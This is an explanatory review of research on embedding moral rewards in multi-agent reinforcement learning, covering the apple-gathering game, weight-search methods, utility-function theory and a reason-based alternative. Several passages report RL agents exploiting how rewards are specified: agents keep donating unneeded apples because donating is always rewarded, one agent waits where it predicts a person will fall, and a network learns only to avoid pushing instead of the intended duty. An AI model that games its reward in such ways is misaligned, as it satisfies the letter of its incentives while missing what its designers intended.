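| Box holds 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% |

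With the moral reward, the efficient agent collected 10 apples for itself and then started donating, and the other agent took apples until it also had enough. Even a box that held a single apple let both agents survive.

In the reported results, inequality also falls as the box gets bigger. The Gini ratio, which is 0 when both agents have the same number of apples and 1 when one agent has them all, drops from 0.6 without the moral reward to 0.08 with the largest box. But the less efficient agent ends up with fewer apples when the box is large than when it is small. The agents are more equal mainly because about 15 apples sit unused in the box. The agents get the moral reward for donating whether or not anybody needs the apples, so they keep filling the box after both are safe.

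The experiment supports the method better than the theorem does, because it is doubtful that the game meets the theorem's condition. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that it does. They consider a state in which both agents have spare apples, the box is partly full and no apples are nearby. With ethical weight w, an agent there receives 0.7w − 1 for donating, −w for taking and 0 for anything else, whatever the other agent does. Donating therefore gives the highest immediate reward if w is above about 1.43.

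That settles what to do with the box in that state, but not where to walk. If the more efficient agent is heading for an apple, the other should go to a different one. Its best move therefore depends on its rival's policy, and no single plan of movement is best against every opponent. The authors acknowledge that testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is an open problem.

They also simplified what the agents could observe. Each agent knew only whether it had no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, which reduced the number of states from more than 5 million to 18,432. But an agent with "too few" cannot tell whether the next apple will be its second or its tenth, so the simplified state no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. Q-learning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only when the state determines these probabilities, so the guarantee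 does not apply here.

As an alternative, the authors kept the two rewards separate and trained agents that could rank the objectives themselves. When the agents put the moral objective first, both survived, but the efficient one finished with about five fewer apples than in the ethical environment. Only the efficient agent survived when they put the individual objective first. The result supports the thesis's argument for changing the environment instead of the learner.

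### Larger environments with deep learning

The original Gathering Game has a much larger map, which makes tabular methods impractical. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks. Five agents, two of them efficient, share a map of 16 by 32 cells, and each agent sees only the 9-by-9 area around it.

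Rodríguez-Soto and his colleagues first trained the agents with an ethical weight of 10, large enough to produce an ethical policy as a reference. They then trained the agents with a weight of 0 and calculated, for each agent, the weight at which the two policies have equal combined totals. For one efficient agent, the individual and moral totals were −164.65 and 15.33 under the reference policy, and −125.33 and −0.28 under the policy trained without moral rewards, which gives a weight of about 2.5. They retrained all the agents at 2.6 and obtained nearly the same moral totals as in the reference. All five agents survived in every simulation, whereas at a weight of 0 there was no simulation in which all five survived.

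*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, presents a second method, which searches for the weight by repeated halving. They train a reference policy with an algorithm that puts the moral objective first, then try a weight halfway between 0 and 10. If the agents trained with it behave about as ethically as the reference, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. The method needed seven training runs for each environment, one for the reference and six for the search.

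The authors applied it to two versions of the game, each with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ states. The weight was 2.5 when two agents were efficient and about 1.72 when four were. They then trained the agents with a different algorithm, in which each agent learned independently. All five agents survived in 100% of runs in the first version and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% without moral rewards.

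The method loses its guarantee at this scale. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues accept that with deep learning the calculated weight is only approximate and the environment may not produce ethical agents. The new definition is also weaker, because it requires at least one ethical Nash equilibrium instead of an ethical dominant equilibrium. Other equilibria may be unethical, and a different learning algorithm could lead agents to one of them. This didn't happen with the algorithms tested, but the experiments covered only variants of one game.

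The halving method's test of success is also loose. It adds up the moral totals of all five agents and accepts a difference of up to 4 from the reference. In the version with four efficient agents, each efficient agent earns only about 7, so one could lose half of its moral reward and the group would still pass. The sum also doesn't show how the benefits are divided among the agents. The one inefficient agent in that version had an individual total of −7.93 under the reference policy but −18.10 in the finished environment. It nearly always survived, but the lower total suggests that it spent longer short of apples.

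In theory, when learning is exact, a weight well above the minimum does no harm. In these experiments, however, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more lowered the individual totals and barely improved the moral ones. When learning is approximate, a designer has to balance the risk that the incentive is too weak against the risk that the agents neglect their own task.

### Leaving the choice to people

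All these methods put the moral objectives in a strict order, which rules out compromise. If every route carried a tiny risk of hitting somebody and staying parked carried none, a car trained to put safety first would stay parked. Few people would want that, but it is hard to say how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

In work on firefighter protocols, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues assume only that people prefer a protocol that does better on every value, which avoids both the ranking and the weights. Among protocols that score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values, this assumption eliminates (5, 0) but leaves the other two, which are both Pareto-optimal.

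A protocol in their model gives each action in each state a number from 0 to 1. An action with 0 is forbidden, one with 1 is obligatory, and a number in between shows how strongly the protocol recommends a permitted action. Every step gets a score from −1 to 1 on each value, as in the clinical work. These scores are the rewards of a MOMDP, so a standard multi-objective algorithm can find the Pareto-optimal protocols. They can also measure how well a new firefighter's behaviour in a simulation fits the department's values.

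In the published procedure, decision-makers choose a protocol from its scores, and the computer then works out the corresponding actions. A fire chief who wanted to judge protocols by the crew's actions under each one would have to ask for several in full before deciding.

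## What rewards can express, and the case against relying on them

A *utility function* turns a value vector into a single number. Ethical embedding uses the simplest kind, a weighted sum of the rewards. Other utility functions can express preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as balance between two objectives. Many researchers therefore look for the policies that are best for at least one utility function and let the user choose among them later.

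In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Rodríguez-Soto, Rodríguez-Aguilar and López-Sánchez reject two assumptions behind this practice: that every utility function has an optimal policy, and that every preference can be written as a utility function. Rodríguez-Soto extends their analysis in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

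### Utility functions with no best policy

In the 2024 counterexample, an agent chooses once between two actions, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it takes the first with probability p, its value vector is (p, 1 − p). Let the utility of (x, y) be 1/|x − y|, or 0 when x = y. The agent's utility is then 1/|2p − 1| when p is not one half, which gives 5 when p is 0.6, 50 when it is 0.51 and 500 when it is 0.501. Utility keeps rising as p gets closer to one half, but it is 0 at exactly one half, so no policy is best.

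This function is artificial, and it can fall when an objective improves. For example, (1, 0) scores 1, but (3, 0) scores 1/3. The 2026 article uses a function that always rises with either objective, x/2 + y plus a bonus of 1 if x is above 0. It could describe somebody who cares mainly about the second objective but doesn't want the first neglected completely. With the same two actions, the score is 2 − p/2 if p is above 0, and 1 if p is 0. The agent should take the first action as rarely as possible without giving it up, but there is no smallest positive probability, so no value of p is best.

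Both functions are discontinuous. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if a utility function is continuous, each individual state of a finite MOMDP has an optimal policy. This is because the value vectors available from a state form a closed, bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set.

However, the best policy for one state may not be best for another. In their example, the agent first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1), with no discounting. The utility function is √(x² + 1) + y/20.

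| State from which the agent judges | Score for choosing (2, 20) | Score for choosing (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Second | 3.24 | 3.21 |

An agent planning from the first state prefers (3, 1), but once it reaches the second state it prefers (2, 20). Rodríguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it is best from the start but not later. Most algorithms check only the starting state, so they would return such a policy without warning. The reversal happens because the second calculation ignores the reward the agent has already received. If the agent added that reward to the rest, it would have no reason to switch in this example.

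One family of functions does guarantee a single policy that is best in every state. These functions take a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, and apply a strictly increasing function to the result, as in e^(2x + y). Applying an increasing function doesn't change which sum is largest, so although the theorem covers many new formulas, their optimal policies are the same as those of the weighted sum alone. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and which conditions are necessary remains an open question.

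This supports the use of weighted sums in ethical embedding. A policy that maximises a weighted sum from the start also maximises it in every state the policy visits. The 2026 theorem extends this to all reachable states, but its proof covers only the visited ones. However, a weighted sum cannot reward balance between objectives. If two actions yield (1, 0) and (0, 1), either always choosing one of them is best or every mixture is equally good.

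### Average results and single outcomes

A designer can apply a utility function to a policy's average rewards, or apply it to each outcome and then average the scores. Rodríguez-Soto illustrates the first approach with a commuter who cares about average travel time over months of trips. The second suits a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment.

The two approaches always agree when utility is a weighted sum, as it is for a commuter who cares only about average time. But suppose the commuter wants each trip to be both quick and scenic, so that utility is the smaller of the total rewards for speed and scenery. Tossing a coin each morning between a quick route worth (1, 0) and a scenic one worth (0, 1) gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which has a utility of 0.5, but every trip has a utility of 0. A patient who tossed a coin between two such treatments would get only one of the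 outcomes, so the relevant calculation is the one that uses the utility of each outcome.

The 2024 paper covers only utilities of averages. The 2026 article adds utilities of single outcomes, for which the guarantees are weaker. Weighted sums, with or without a constant, are the only functions for which it proves that one policy is best from every state. Even with a single objective and an increasing utility function, the choice that is best from the start may not be best from a later state. In one example, the agent receives 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. The utility function drops steeply below 20. From the start, the gamble has an expected utility of 300 and the certain reward 290, because the first 10 keeps every total at 20 or more. From the second state, the gamble has an expected utility of 155 and the certain reward 181.

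For continuous functions, the article again concludes that each state has an optimal policy that needs no memory of earlier steps. The proof assumes, as Rodríguez-Soto believes but does not prove, that a policy without memory can produce any total that a policy with memory can.

Even if the assumption is true, the conclusion is too strong. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5, and its utility is again the smaller total. If it takes the first action once and the second from then on, its totals are (1, 1) and its utility is 1. No policy can do better, because the two totals always add up to 2. But the agent has to remember that it has already taken the first action. Without memory, it can either repeat one action, which gives a utility of 0, or choose at random each time, which gives an average utility below 1. The assumption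 holds here, since random choices could happen to produce the same sequence. The proof compares policies without memory only with each other, so it does not show that the best of them is optimal overall.

### How weights can reproduce a ranking

The second assumption fails for lexicographic orders, in which a lower-ranked objective only breaks ties. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues consider three actions with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first objective ranks higher. The function 10x + y scores them 10, 1 and 11, which ranks them correctly.

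A fixed weight can fail to reproduce the lexicographic order when the agent chooses at random. If the agent takes the third action 99% of the time and the second action otherwise, its value vector is (0.99, 1). With a weight of 10, this scores 10.9, while (1, 0) scores 10, even though the lexicographic order ranks (1, 0) higher. A weight of 1,000 would rank these two correctly, but it would still score a policy that takes the third action 99.99% of the time above (1, 0). No weight is large enough for every mixture. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that non-linear functions can't represent the order in general either.

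Yet ethical embedding uses weights to make agents follow a lexicographic order. This is possible because the weights only have to rank the best policy first. In the example, any positive weights rank (1, 1) first. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues call a utility function *quasi-representative* if it has the same best policies as the preference it stands for. For a lexicographic order, suitable weights exist in every finite environment, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare with the best one.

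The 2024 paper also proves that a quasi-representative function exists for any preference that can compare every pair of options, is transitive and has a best policy in each state. The function used in the proof assigns positive numbers to the best value vectors and 0 to everything else. A designer would have to know the best policies before writing such a function, so the theorem can't replace the embedding algorithm.

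Rodríguez-Soto extends this theorem to utilities of single outcomes, but the extension has exceptions. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a fair coin over giving either child the treat outright. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't be higher than both, and at best all three options tie. A utility of averages can express the preference because it can peak at (0.5, 0.5).

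### Moral reasons or only incentives

Some critics object to using rewards for ethics at all. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that rewards presuppose consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be restated in consequentialist terms. Dargasz also objects that when two duties conflict, the agent resolves the conflict by arithmetic, and nobody directly controls the result.

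The 2022 definition of a moral value partly answers Dargasz's objection, because an agent is penalised for pushing somebody regardless of what happens afterwards. As long as an ethical policy exists, the result is what a duty-based theory would require. Otherwise, the objection applies in full.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* asks whether a reward can count as a moral reason. It finds two problems with the usual approach of using one function to supply the moral reward. First, there are often several reasons for and against an action, but the agent receives only one number. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it is doubtful that they can always be added together. An agent trained this way can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward.

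Rodríguez-Soto's method keeps more information than this. His norms are explicit, and the version for several values has a separate reward for each. A designer who keeps the separate totals can explain that an agent waited because moving would have broken a particular norm. But the agent learns from the combined number, so it has an incentive to wait without having the designer's reason for waiting. That is consistent with his aim of making moral behaviour rewarding even for an agent with no interest in morality, but it is a weakness if people expect the agent to justify its actions.

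### The two approaches on a bridge

Dargasz built an alternative and compared it with ethical embedding. Her agent learns rules that connect facts to duties, such as "if somebody is in the water, rescue them". It also learns which duties take priority when they conflict. A *moral judge*, currently a computer program, corrects the agent's reasoning case by case. Separate neural networks then carry out the duties.

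In her simulation, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by bumping into them, and people sometimes fall into the water and need rescuing. The judge taught the reason-based agent to put rescue first. Over 1,000 episodes, both agents made every delivery and rescued everyone who fell in, but the reason-based agent pushed somebody off the bridge in 44 episodes, while the agent trained by ethical embedding never did. The ethical embedding agent had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also went to where a person was about to fall and waited there.

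Dargasz regards this as overfitting, because the agent relied on details of one simulation that a real rescuer would not know, such as how long a person could stay afloat. The criticism is reasonable, but an agent that can predict an accident should use the prediction. The agent's good behaviour also depended partly on the size of the rewards. Waiting slightly reduced the discounted reward for a rescue, so when somebody blocked the way, no policy could both obey the norm and earn the most praise. The 2022 guarantee does not cover such a case. The agent waited because the penalty for pushing was much larger than the reward lost by a short delay.

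Dargasz then moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge. The agent trained by ethical embedding rescued people in only 61 of the 791 episodes in which somebody fell in. Her reason-based agent also did badly, rescuing people in 99 of 396. She repaired it by retraining one network, but to repair the ethical-embedding agent she had to recalculate the ethical weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2, and retrain the whole agent. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the weight calculation exceeded her two-hour limit. The halving method that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues developed would avoid this calculation, but not the retraining.

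Her approach also faces the problem of writing good rewards. The judge meant that the robot should stay off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid pushing people, because that was what its reward penalised. The agent could therefore reason correctly about its duty and still perform it in a way the judge had not intended.

### Who writes the norms

Somebody has to choose the norms in both approaches. Rodríguez-Soto treats this as a separate ethical question, and in his hospital work he asks doctors and nurses. Dargasz wants people to replace the programmed judge eventually, but she acknowledges it is unclear who should have that authority. She suggests involving ethicists and using methods for combining many people's views.

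In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) argue that methods relying entirely on handwritten norms will probably miss many social norms, because these are numerous and keep changing. This is a general criticism, not one aimed at Rodríguez-Soto. They propose combining written rules for safety and law with social norms learned from human behaviour.

If the agent chooses an action that breaks a written rule, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead. The agent also has a *reputation* between 0 and 1, which falls when it departs from either kind of norm and recovers gradually. The system multiplies positive task rewards by this number and makes negative ones worse when reputation is low, so an agent that behaves badly receives less reward until its reputation recovers.

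They tested the system on a simulated car crossing a busy junction. Human-like drivers took between 217 and 225 time steps. With only the written rules, the agent took about 150 and accelerated aggressively. With only the learned norms, it took about 160 and drove through without giving way. With both, it took about 225, and its driving did not differ significantly from the human-like data in a statistical test.

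The result shows that obeying written rules does not guarantee considerate driving. Rodríguez-Soto could add a norm against harsh acceleration, much as his car experiment penalised bumps, but somebody would first have to notice that the norm was missing. His objection to copying people also applies here, since the simulated drivers sometimes broke the speed limit. Varys and colleagues reduce this problem by letting written rules override learned ones. Their filter also works during training, when ethical embedding offers no protection.

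### Strict priority and compromise

In another of Dargasz's tests, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot can take the shortest route to them or a slightly longer one that lets it deliver its package on the way. Both agents take the shortest route. Dargasz thinks the small detour would probably be morally acceptable, so she questions strict priority in both her own method and Rodríguez-Soto's.

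Rodríguez-Soto proposes either leaving optional good deeds out of the moral value or letting people choose among Pareto-optimal policies. Neither approach tells an agent how much delay is acceptable. A designer could choose a smaller weight, but would then lose the guarantee of ethical behaviour. A non-linear utility function could instead treat any rescue within a few minutes as good enough and then give weight to delivering the package. But according to his theory, a sharp cut-off might leave the agent with no optimal policy, and even a smooth one might make the agent change its plan halfway.

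Developers of language models face similar choices. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score for risky prompts and for answers that scored low on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise, instead of adding the two in a weighted sum. Rodríguez-Soto's published experiments use small simulated worlds, games and protocols, not language models. His exact algorithm has to work through every state, which is impossible for a language model because each possible text is a different state. The halving method could in principle work, but each weight it tried would require another training run.
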